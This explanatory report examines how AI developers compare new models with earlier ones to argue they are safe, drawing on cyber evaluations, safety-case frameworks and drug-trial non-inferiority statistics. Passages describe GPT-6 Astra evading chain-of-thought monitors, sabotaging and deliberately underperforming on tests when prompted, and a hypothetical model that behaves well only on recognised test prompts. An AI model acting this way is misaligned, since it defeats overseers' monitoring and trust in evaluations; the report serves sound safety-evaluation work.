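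A model weaker than one already assessed needs the same safeguards only if the earlier assessment relied on them. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. If Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6 acceptable because the company can monitor and ban users, that judgement would not cover GLM-5.2, which anyone can run in private. The judgement could cover GLM-5.2 if Anthropic had instead shown that Opus 4.6 was too weak to do serious harm even with no safeguards.

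### How fast a new capability can appear

AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

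The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

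The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave this later version to its partners. A developer that used "Mythos Preview" as a reference model would therefore have to say which version it meant. Companies that build products on another developer's model have a harder problem, because the model can change without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*).

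These simulations have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. But earlier models could not carry out an attack from start to finish even on a poorly defended network.

Tests of separate skills gave less warning. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2026) summary of AISI's findings, Mythos was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual tasks but was the first to chain them into a complete intrusion. UC Today reports that Mythos's success rate of more than 85% on "apprentice" tasks was broadly comparable to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

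As with the steps of a laboratory project, small gains on each step of an attack can combine into a large gain overall. A model that succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time finishes the attack 19% of the time, while one that succeeds 98% of the time finishes it 52% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often retry, but an evaluator who dismissed the three-point difference as measurement error could miss a much larger difference in what the model can do.

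### Old capabilities with new tools and uses

A model can become more dangerous without new training. The EU Code treats access to tools, computing power and physical systems as possible sources of risk in addition to the model's own capabilities.

AISI's results show that a model's measured performance can depend on its computing budget. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each short task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest of these tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. In the network simulation, Mythos Preview kept getting further as its budget rose to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have helped more. Two models that perform equally on a small budget may therefore differ on a large one. If the developer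 compares them on the small budget but sells the new model with the large one, the comparison doesn't cover the new model as customers will use it.

A model's use can change as well. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included long-term memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If the first model had helped one research team and its equally capable successor could change Android's code, comparing their test scores would miss the most important difference between them.

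### Losing a property that made the old model safe

Some safety arguments also depend on what developers can observe. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers calls this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that this kind of monitoring worked less well on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

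These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are weak evidence that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But the findings weaken any argument that "we would notice if the model misbehaved".

Losing this property can also distort other comparisons. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If, to use invented numbers, each model misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught Sol 90 times and Astra 45 times, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, but a developer needs to know how well its monitors work on each model before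 comparing the number of flags.

Safety experts also worried about Astra's use of "looped Transformers", networks that run the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not necessarily think this had made Astra harder to monitor, but feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Under a purely comparative standard, another developer could defend an opaque model by showing that it was no harder to monitor than Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard could set a minimum that didn't depend on the latest model.

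### When "the model can't do it" stops being true

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make that a model won't cause harm. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause harm even without safeguards, a control argument is that the safeguards prevent harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause harm but consistently behaves well. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) found that developers relied mainly on inability arguments.

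Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how an inability argument usually works:

1. Testers identify ways in which people, or the model itself, could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. They design "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause the harm.
3. They train the model on these tasks to draw out its full ability, and it still fails.
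4. The developer argues that the model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

Goemans and colleagues apply this to hacking. They ask, among other things, whether the model could raise a technically minded person with no hacking experience to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the hacker must find a hidden piece of text. Developers can concentrate on the easiest ways of causing harm, on the reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage anything harder.

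An inability argument for one model can easily be reused for a weaker model, which should fail wherever the first one failed, but it can't be reused for a stronger one. Such arguments may not last long. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Once a model passes the proxy tasks, its developer can no longer cite failure on them as evidence that the model is safe. The model isn't necessarily dangerous, because the real attack may be harder than the tasks. The developer can look for a harder task that the model still fails, or argue that the model's safeguards will hold. The argument from safeguards needs new evidence, because the old model's safety never depended on them.

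Suppose attackers send a model 1,000 requests for help, and a filter lets 5% through. The old model's 50 answers are useless, so no attacks succeed. The new model has the same filter, so a comparison of the two filters would find no difference. But one in ten of the new model's answers leads to a successful attack, so five attacks succeed.

| | Old model can't help | Old model helps slightly | New model |
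|---|---|---|---|
| Requests let through, out of 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Successful attacks per answer | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Successful attacks | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the old model had helped attackers slightly, the developer could calculate how much better its filter had to become. Letting through 5 requests instead of 50 would bring the new model back to the old model's 0.5 successful attacks. But if the old model couldn't help at all, the new one can match it only with a filter that never fails. The developer then needs an absolute standard for how many successful attacks would be acceptable.

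OpenAI had to make this kind of change for Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, including encrypting copies of the model and monitoring everything it does.

Inability arguments can also fail before a model improves. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The outside reviewers replied that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software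 error sent millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes. These were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose, but they undermine the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

The reviewers also pointed out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to build an ability that the argument partly depended on the model not having. They recommended that such a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

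### What can still be compared

Even if a new model has crossed a threshold, a developer can compare how well its safeguards and its predecessor's resist known attacks. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to see whether old weaknesses had returned. Because attackers will invent new jailbreaks, it also attacked Astra with its latest automated tools. Still, a safeguard twice as good as the previous model's may not be enough for a new model that is ten times as helpful to attackers.

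Developers can compare behaviour on tasks that both models can do, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. This is good evidence about everyday work but much weaker evidence about situations that only the new model can reach. For example, if the older model always gets stuck halfway through a network attack, its behaviour gives no information about whether the new model, having taken over the network, would stop there or move on to another network.

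After release, developers can compare incident rates. Lee and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on the levels that would trigger a review. The unit matters because newer models often work on longer tasks. If the old model caused 2 incidents in 10,000 tasks of ten minutes each, and the new one caused 4 in 10,000 tasks of two hours each, the new model's rate would be twice as high per task but only a sixth as high per hour. If people will use the new model for as many tasks as the old one, the rate per task is the better guide to total harm.

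### Capabilities nobody tested

All these comparisons can miss a capability that nobody thought to test. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas engineers usually design a machine to a specification. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the core difficulty for AI safety cases may be not knowing whether the list of dangers is complete.

A full assessment faces this problem too, but a comparison makes it worse because the tests often date from the older model and may be too easy for the new one. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks on every attempt, so even a much stronger successor could not score higher on them. The successor would therefore pass under a rule requiring scores no higher than the reference model's.

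Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a related argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores near the top of a test would be weak evidence for this. The stronger evidence is that GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished The Last Ones, a test that was still hard for both, in 3 of 10 attempts.

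Goemans and colleagues propose a partial answer for attacks that nobody can foresee. The developer monitors how people use the model and how the threat changes, commits to revising its safety case if it finds something new, and prepares to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Developers also can't take an open-weight model offline.

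### Splitting the claim

A developer can compare the new model with the old one where nothing important has changed, and fully assess whatever is new. Lee and colleagues describe safety cases built from parts that developers can update separately. The EU Code allows something similar, since a developer repeating a full assessment need not redo earlier parts that are still appropriate. Here is how the work might divide for an invented model:

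| Risk | What has changed since the reference | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nothing relevant | Compares the two models |
| Cyberattacks | Can now complete long attacks | Fully assesses the new capability |
| Manipulation | Same skill, but can now make phone calls | Fully assesses the new use |
| Loss of control | Same skill, but its reasoning is harder to monitor | Finds another way to detect misbehaviour, and tests it |

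But these risks affect one another. A model that can break into networks might steal restricted research from a laboratory, which would make it more useful for building a biological weapon even though its biology scores hadn't changed. The developer can rely on the comparison in the first row only after checking that the new hacking ability doesn't add to the biological weapons risk.

The effects of losing a property are especially hard to confine to one row. If the developer also read the model's chain of thought to catch people planning biological attacks, weaker monitoring would require revisiting that assessment as well. Assessing each category separately can also miss risks that combine them. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noted that the company's framework assessed misuse and misalignment separately and left out cases in which both occur together.

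Splitting also becomes harder when one company builds on another's model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model, which they could build into their own, but that developers don't currently provide one. A customer told only that the new version is "at least as safe" can't tell which parts of its own safety argument it has to redo.

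## How can a test show that a new model is no worse than the old one?

A small test can easily miss a large difference in safety, so a developer who runs the same tests on a new model and its predecessor and finds no statistically significant difference could wrongly report that the new model is just as safe. Suppose the old model gives a harmful answer to 10 of 500 test prompts and the new one to 20. The measured failure rate has doubled, from 2% to 4%, yet the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

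A developer that releases every new model its tests don't show to be worse has a reason to test badly, because collecting less data makes it less likely to find a difference. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a new model's true score is 0.20 below the old one's, the largest acceptable drop is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. Under this rule, the developer would release the model about 56% of the time.

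### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject it. If *p*(old) and *p*(new) are the true failure rates and *m* is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

- **Null hypothesis:** *p*(new) − *p*(old) ≥ *m*. The new model is worse by at least the margin.
- **Alternative:** *p*(new) − *p*(old) < *m*. The new model is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin.

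The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the new model passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin *m*. A model that is worse by the full margin then has about a 2.5% chance of passing. Less data widens the interval and makes the test harder to pass. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the bad model would pass a non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

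Here are four invented results with a margin of 1 percentage point:

| Prompts per model | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.1) | No | No |
| 500 | 10 | 11 | 0.2 (−1.6 to 2.0) | No | No |
| 4,100 | 82 | 90 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | No | Yes |
| 40,000 | 800 | 960 | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | Yes | Yes |

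The second and third models have the same measured difference, but only the third developer has enough data to rule out a difference of 1 point. The fourth model is almost certainly worse than its predecessor but still passes because the increase is smaller than the margin.

Some researchers instead use an equivalence test, which also checks that the new item isn't much *better* than the old one. Regulators need this for generic drugs because too strong a dose is also a problem. For the safety of AI models, the one-sided test is usually enough.

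### How many prompts a test needs

If the two models are in fact equally safe, the number of prompts needed for each model is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the failure rate. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the developer is willing to pass a model that is worse by the margin, and is 1.96 for 2.5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on how often the developer wants an equally safe model to pass, and is 1.28 for 90%. With these values, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is about 10.5.

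If the failure rate is 2% and the margin is 1 percentage point, the test requires about 4,100 prompts per model (10.5 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²). If the failure rate is 0.1% and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, it requires about 84,000.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The number also rises quickly if the new model is slightly worse than the old one. If its true failure rate is 2.5% instead of 2%, it is still within the 1-point margin, but the developer needs about 18,500 prompts per model for a 90% chance of showing that.

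A developer needs fewer prompts if both models get the same ones and the developer looks at where the results differ. Suppose each model fails on 2% of prompts, but the failures mostly overlap, so that on only 1% of prompts does one model fail and the other succeed. The developer then needs about 1,050 prompts instead of 4,100. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) estimated the saving from 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which are cheaper to run. Comparing the results question by question reduced the number of test questions needed to about a quarter.

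*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that evaluators who treat paired results as independent overestimate the uncertainty in the difference between the models, which makes it harder to detect that a model has got worse. In a non-inferiority test, the same mistake makes it harder to approve a good model, which is a safer error.

Equal failure rates can also hide large changes in behaviour. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. The same could happen with harmful requests. A new model might refuse 50 requests that the old one answered and answer 50 that the old one refused. If the old model's 50 answers were about picking locks and the new model's are about nerve agents, the risk has risen even though the failure rate is the same. The developer should therefore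 look at the prompts on which the models differ as well as the totals.

### How drug regulators choose the margin

Drug companies typically use non-inferiority trials when an effective drug already exists and it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration explains how to set the margin in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which uses two margins:

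- **M1** is the whole effect of the old drug compared with a placebo. If the new drug could be worse than the old one by this much, it might not work at all.
- **M2** is the largest loss of effect that is clinically acceptable. It can't be larger than M1, and is usually smaller.

The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA used this cautious figure as M1. It required a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved the drug.

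The FDA's guidance is about whether drugs work, and states that it gives no recommendations on using these trials to evaluate safety. Its method doesn't carry over directly to harm from AI models, because M2 is a share of a known benefit. The closest equivalent is the effect of a model's safeguards. Suppose a model answers 80% of harmful requests without safeguards and 2% with them. A rule that the new model must keep half of this 78-point effect would let it answer 41% of harmful requests.

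A developer has to start by deciding how much extra harm it would accept. If it expects 100,000 harmful requests a year and would accept 50 more harmful answers, the margin is 0.05 percentage points. A margin of 1 point would allow 1,000 more. The smaller margin can require twenty times as much testing, as in the examples above, so developers will be tempted to choose a larger one to make testing easier. The same problem arises in drug trials. The FDA acknowledges that large heart-disease trials seldom aim to show that a new drug keeps more than half of the old drug's effect, because the trials would become too big to run. The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, requires companies to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and warns that no single rule covers every situation.

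The FDA's experience also shows that a margin in percentage points can become too loose when the baseline rate falls. Death rates after heart attacks fell, so a drug that prevented the same share of deaths prevented fewer deaths per 100 patients. The FDA therefore used the ratio of death rates for later drugs of this type. An AI developer has the same problem when it changes its test prompts. A 1-point margin allows the failure rate to rise from 2% to 3% on difficult prompts, but on easier prompts, where the old model fails 0.2% of the time, it allows a sixfold rise to 1.2%. A developer could limit the ratio between the two models' failure rates on the test, then estimate how many extra harmful answers per year that limit would allow and check that the total is acceptable.

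### Choosing a margin for language models

Researchers who test language models often choose margins with little justification. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which compares methods of spotting a model's mistakes, uses a margin of 0.02 on its accuracy measure and says this figure has not been externally validated. The choice of margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares methods of directing text to different parts of a language model. Five of the ten pairs of methods were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

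*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives a better reason for its margin of 5 points. Weaker models scored 30 to 48 points away from the eight leading ones, so a 5-point difference among the leaders would matter little to someone choosing a model. This would be a poor reason for a safety margin, because a 5-point increase in harmful answers is serious even if some other model is 40 points worse.

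*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) adapts the drug-trial rule of keeping half the effect to image generators. It sets the margin at half the effect or twice the measurement's standard error, whichever is larger. This avoids an unrealistically tight margin, but a noisier test can have a looser one. If the effect and the standard error were both 1 point, the margin would be 2 points, and a system that had lost the whole effect could pass. The FDA prevents this by never allowing the margin (M2) to exceed the whole effect (M1).

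Developers should also set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer could find that its interval went up to 1.8 points and then announce a margin of 2. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives margins from its data, but cautions that they show only which differences the data rule out, not that the remaining differences are small enough to ignore. Singh examined 16 claims of equivalence from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. He checked whether readers could verify the claims, not whether they were true.

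### Could the test have found a difference?

Two drugs can perform equally in a trial because both work or because neither does. A non-inferiority trial is therefore informative only if it could have distinguished an effective drug from an ineffective one. Regulators call this ability **assay sensitivity**. For conditions such as depression and pain, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish a working drug from a placebo, so the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials of these treatments may be uninformative.

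Careless work can help a company show that its drug is no worse than another, though it usually hurts a company trying to show that its drug is better. If patients forget to take their pills, the results of the two groups become more alike. An AI developer who makes little effort to draw out harmful behaviour gets the same advantage. Suppose skilled attackers can make the old model help them 2% of the time and the new one 10% of the time. If the developer tests only polite, direct requests, which both models always refuse, the measured difference is zero. The test also takes fewer prompts to pass. When neither model fails, 1,000 prompts are enough to rule out a difference of 1 percentage point, compared with 4,100 when both fail 2% of the time.

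Drug trials can include a third group to check that they are sensitive enough to detect a difference. ICH E10, an international guideline that the FDA also publishes, recommends trials that compare the new drug with both the old drug and a placebo. If the old drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial wasn't sensitive enough. The guideline also covers side effects, which are closer to the AI case. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does.

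An AI developer could include in its tests a model it knows to be dangerous, such as a version of the new model trained to stop refusing. OpenAI tested such a version of gpt-oss. If the tests can't distinguish the dangerous model from the old one, they can't show that the new one is as safe. Ideally, the dangerous model would be worse than the old one by only about the margin, since a test that detects a model that never refuses might still miss a difference of 1 point. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a variant that differed from the closest of the others by 0.033, slightly more than its main margin of 0.03, and the test detected the difference.

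A known-bad model doesn't help if the new model can recognise tests. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, whether or not it is being tested. The new one gives them to 5% of real requests, but it recognises 80% of test prompts and behaves perfectly on those, so it fails only 1% of the test. It appears half as risky as the old model but is two and a half times as risky. The known-bad model would still fail often, which would wrongly reassure the developer that the test was working. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, so the worry is not just theoretical. Developers can look for the problem by comparing test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

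### Does the old model still perform as it once did?

A non-inferiority trial also depends on the **constancy assumption**, which is that the old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Doctors have since started using other effective drugs, so nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add as much. The FDA says this uncertainty is largely impossible to quantify.

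An old AI model can become riskier even if its parameters don't change. Suppose a developer judged the old model acceptable when attackers could get past its safeguards 2% of the time. Someone then publishes a better jailbreak, and the rate rises to 10%. The developer tests the new model and finds a rate of 10.5%. That is within a 1-percentage-point margin of the old model's current rate, but more than five times the rate at which the developer accepted the old model.

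The developer needs to test both models side by side and also compare the old model's current failure rate with its failure rate when the developer accepted it. If the old model now fails much more often, a test showing that the new model is no worse is no longer a reason to release it.

The method of measurement has to stay the same too. Singh took one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems and changed only the software that picks out the final answer. The model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a developer scores the old and new models with different software, it could find a large change in safety where there was none, or miss a real one. It can avoid this by keeping the old model's answers and rescoring them with the software it uses for the new ones.

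### Testing many risks and many versions

A developer usually wants to show that a new model is no worse on several risks at once, so the model should have to pass a separate test for each. Zhang and colleagues explain that the developer doesn't have to make each test stricter because there are several. A model that is unacceptably worse on biology must still pass the biology test, and it has only about a 2.5% chance of doing so, however many other tests there are.

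Requiring a new model to pass every test makes it more likely that an equally safe model will be rejected. If such a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. To raise this to about 90%, it needs a 99% chance of passing each test. In the example with a 2% failure rate and a 1-point margin, that takes about 7,200 prompts per model for each risk instead of 4,100.

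By contrast, a rule that releases a model unless tests show it is worse becomes more lenient as measures are added. Statisticians normally demand stronger evidence from each test when they run many, to avoid false alarms, and under this rule that adjustment makes harm harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed on one measure and better on all the others. The model passed under this rule in 92.7% of trials with one measure and 99.7% with 32. It passed a non-inferiority test with 32 measures in 2.6% of trials.

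Developers can also undermine a sound test by using it on many versions of a model. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a developer tested 100 unacceptable versions on the same data, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Requiring stronger evidence to allow for the number of versions reduced this to 3%. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing one version first, testing it on fresh data and keeping the old model if it fails. Their simulated scores don't come from language models. When they tried the procedure on a small digit-recognition task, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data to approve a new one.

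Checking the results as they come in causes a similar problem. A developer that recalculates the interval after every 100 prompts, and stops as soon as the model passes, gives a bad model many chances to pass by luck. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) uses a type of confidence limit that remains valid however often the developer checks.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The sample-size formula assumes that each prompt provides independent evidence, but evaluators often write several versions of the same request. Suppose a set of 4,100 prompts consists of 410 scenarios, each worded in ten ways. If a model that fails on one wording tends to fail on the others, with a correlation of 0.5, the set provides only as much evidence as about 745 independent prompts.

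Evaluators can correct for this by treating each scenario, not each prompt, as the unit of evidence. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for data grouped this way. The correction widens the interval, so a developer that skips it may approve a model on much weaker evidence than it thinks.

### What researchers have tested so far

Few researchers have applied these tests to language models, and the published examples mostly concern accuracy, bias or consistency, with little on severe harm.

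*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes closest to a safety comparison. It tests whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks change when developers add software that makes the model work in steps or divides a task among several copies of it. The equivalence margin is 2 points in either direction, which the researchers consider the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. On a test of social bias, a method that alternates reasoning with actions changed the score by 0.2 points and was equivalent to using the model alone. Dividing the task among several copies lowered the score by 7.6 points, a change that a developer testing only the model itself would have missed.

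*NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored high enough to be compared met it, although four had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. This is a reasonable finding about puzzles, but for a model that receives 100,000 harmful requests a year, an increase of 4.8 points in the rate of harmful answers would mean 4,800 more of them a year.

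Usama and Qadir test model updates by measuring how much behaviour changes, rather than whether it gets worse. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of question the update should affect, such as medical ones. The update passes if it changes the model's answers to no more than 5% of all other questions. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Updates trained in the usual ways did badly. When an update was for a particular subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the answers it changed were on the declared topic. The medical and legal updates moved overall accuracy on other topics by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Updates could pass the test, with a few hundred to a few thousand questions, if the developer also trained the new model to match the old one's answers on ordinary prompts.

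These results apply mainly to multiple-choice questions. Usama and Qadir found that in open-ended conversation, processing an unchanged model's prompts in different groups altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses. No update could pass a 5% limit, because the old model couldn't pass it when compared with itself. A developer comparing open-ended answers should therefore first measure how much the old model's answers vary from run to run, and may need to run each prompt many times.

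### Attackers who adapt

Statistical tests can show that a new model is no worse on a particular set of prompts, but attackers choose their prompts deliberately and keep trying until one works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A more realistic test would give teams of attackers the same amount of time with each model and count how many teams succeed. But each team provides only one result, so if half the teams can break the old model and the margin is 10 percentage points, the developer needs about 525 teams for each model. Measuring how long each team takes would give more information, but showing a small difference this way would still be expensive.

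Reusing known jailbreaks takes less work than finding new ones, but it biases the comparison in favour of the new model. ICH E10 describes the same bias in drug trials, where a new drug will look better than it is if many of the patients have already failed to respond to the old one. Suppose a developer collects prompts that got past the old model on the first try, but each works only 30% of the time. The old model's recorded failure rate on this set is 100%, but an exact copy of it would fail only about 30% of the time. Running both models on the prompts again would remove this error, but the prompts would still be ones people had designed for the old model, and attackers would go on to design others for the new one.

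### Harms that are too rare to sample

The number of prompts becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If the margin is half the old model's failure rate, the formula simplifies to about 84 divided by that rate:

| Old model's failure rate | Margin | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 84,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 840,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 84 million |

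A developer might be able to run 84 million automated prompts, but not 84 million long hacking exercises or laboratory experiments. If it runs 10,000 trials of each model and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the new model's failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300, which is about 300 times higher than 1 in a million.

In practice, the developer has to measure something more common than the rare harm, such as how often the model answers a dangerous request, and assume that the harm changes in proportion. That assumption is reasonable only if the two models' answers are equally useful to an attacker.

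## Why does approval by comparison work for generic drugs and biosimilars?

About 90% of the prescription drugs dispensed by US pharmacies are generics, according to *Bioequivalence trials for the approval of generic drugs in Saudi Arabia*. Their makers showed that each generic delivers the same ingredient into the blood at about the same speed and in about the same amount as the original drug, without repeating the trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. This approach works well, but it depends on conditions that most AI models don't meet.

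### The generic route since 1984

Congress created the modern generic route in a 1984 law usually known as the Hatch-Waxman Amendments. A company that wants to sell a generic files an "abbreviated" application and compares its product with a reference drug, usually the original brand-name product. Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*, a review by FDA staff, list four requirements:

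1. The generic contains the same amount of the same active ingredient, in the same form (such as a tablet), and meets standards of strength and purity.
2. It is **bioequivalent** to the reference, meaning that the ingredient reaches the bloodstream at an equivalent rate and to an equivalent extent.
3. It has an adequate label.
4. Its manufacturer follows the same quality rules as the maker of the original.

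The FDA assumes that an ingredient has the same effect once it is in the blood, whichever tablet it came from. So if a generic produces the same blood concentrations as the original, the trials of the original are also evidence about the generic.

### How a bioequivalence study works

Most studies enrol 24 to 36 healthy adults and use a **crossover** design. Each volunteer takes a single dose of one product and, after the drug has left the body, a single dose of the other. Half take the generic first. The researchers compare each person's results on the two products, so differences between people in weight or metabolism mostly cancel out.

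After each dose, the researchers take blood samples over many hours and plot the drug's concentration. They then calculate two quantities:

- **Peak concentration** is the highest level the drug reaches, and is a rough guide to how fast the body absorbs it.
- **Total exposure** is the area under the curve, and shows how much of the drug reaches the blood.

The FDA's medical experts decided that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration is not clinically significant. A generic's manufacturer therefore has to pass two one-sided tests, each a non-inferiority test with a 20% margin. One shows that the generic's concentration is no more than 20% below the original's, and the other shows that the original's is no more than 20% below the generic's. Researchers express both results as generic divided by original, so the lower limit is 80% and the upper limit is 1/0.8, or 125%.

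A generic must pass two statistical tests on both peak concentration and total exposure, and each test allows a 5% chance of error. Passing both tests on a measure is equivalent to having the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original drug's average between 80% and 125%.

In a simple crossover study, the interval runs from *ratio* ÷ *k* to *ratio* × *k*, where:

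*k* = exp(*t* × *s* × √(2/*n*))

Here *n* is the number of volunteers, *s* measures how much one person's exposure varies from dose to dose (as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and *t* is a constant that depends on *n*. With 24 volunteers, *t* is 1.717. If exposure typically varies by 20% from dose to dose, *s* is about 0.2 and *k* is about 1.10. Here are some invented results for total exposure:

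| Generic | Volunteers | Variation from dose to dose | Measured ratio | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 20% | 95% | 86% to 105% | Passes |
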